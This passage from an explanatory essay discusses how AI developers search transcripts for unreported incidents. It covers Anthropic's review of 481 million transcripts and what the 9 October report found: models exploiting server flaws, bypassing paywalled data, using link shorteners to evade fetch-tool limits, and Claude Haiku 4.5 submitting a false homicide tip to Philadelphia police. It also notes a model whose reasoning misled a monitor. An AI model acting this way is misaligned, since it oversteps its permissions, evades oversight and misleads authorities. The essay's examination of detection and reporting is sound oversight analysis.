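- A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent.
- Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

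The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, about eight months after the January incident.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful check on the method, but a search that catches only 47 percent of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it designed the search. It is more reassuring that Mythos 5's reasoning, which had misled the offline monitor, did not stop this search from finding the incident.

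The other 472 million transcripts got only the first scan. That scan was a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, but an agent that sabotaged an experiment inside the company might leave no web address for it to find. It is also uncertain what share of the internet break-ins the scan caught. To show by random sampling that it had missed fewer than about 100 incidents, Anthropic would need to review around 14 million of these transcripts and find no incidents. People could never read that many, but it is only about one and a half times the number Claude had just reviewed.

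The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. It adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that doesn't search therefore has less to report, which gives it an unfair advantage. A rule could reduce that advantage by requiring developers to publish how many discards they checked and how they chose which ones to check, even when they found nothing.

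### The false police tip

The review that began in July soon turned to less serious incidents. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
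- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

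Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it notified the police, so faster reporting could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Most of the improvement would have to come from checking transcripts sooner.

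The police could not have complained earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so they learned of it only from Anthropic. Discarding the tip was correct and may have saved detectives time, but it also hid the only sign outside Anthropic that something had gone wrong. Both organisations had a record of the incident, and it went unread at both for ten weeks.

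The tip also shows why anyone who reports "no other incidents" has to say what they were looking for. A human or AI reviewer searching for hacked servers has no reason to report a web form. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first looked for cases as severe as the break-ins, found none, and only then looked for less severe ones.

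Rijo notes that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour. So outsiders cannot tell whether the published cases are a large or small part of the total. The review was still under way in October, with a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts left to check. Anthropic had meanwhile switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

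### Doubts on the public record

The Supreme Court does not sample its denied petitions, but justices sometimes publish their doubts about a denial. A justice who thinks the Court should have taken a case can publish a dissent from the denial, as Justice White was known for doing when appeals courts disagreed with one another. A justice who agrees with the denial can still publish a statement explaining that the issue deserves attention in a later case.

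Relisting is a weaker sign of doubt about a denial. The public docket shows when the justices have carried a petition over to another conference, but not why. A justice may be writing a dissent, or the justices may be checking for an obstacle to deciding the case. Relisting differs from "holding" a petition, which Palmer describes as waiting for the decision in another case. A held petition shows that two cases are connected, but not necessarily that any justice doubted the denial.

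These traces let lawyers and scholars find denials that at least one justice considered doubtful, and future petitioners can learn from them which arguments might succeed. But they come only from petitions that a justice noticed, and the great majority of petitions never reach the discuss list. If a clerk overlooked a strong argument in one of those petitions and no justice caught it, nobody had a reason to dissent.

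A developer could keep similar records by letting reviewers note a doubt when they close a case, and having someone else reread the case a few months later. Suppose reviewers close 1,000 cases and note doubts about 50. A second reader finds 10 real problems in those 50, and 5 more in a random tenth of the other 950. The cases with noted doubts are the best place to look, since one in five has a real problem, but the sample suggests that the other 950 contain about 50 problems, five times as many.
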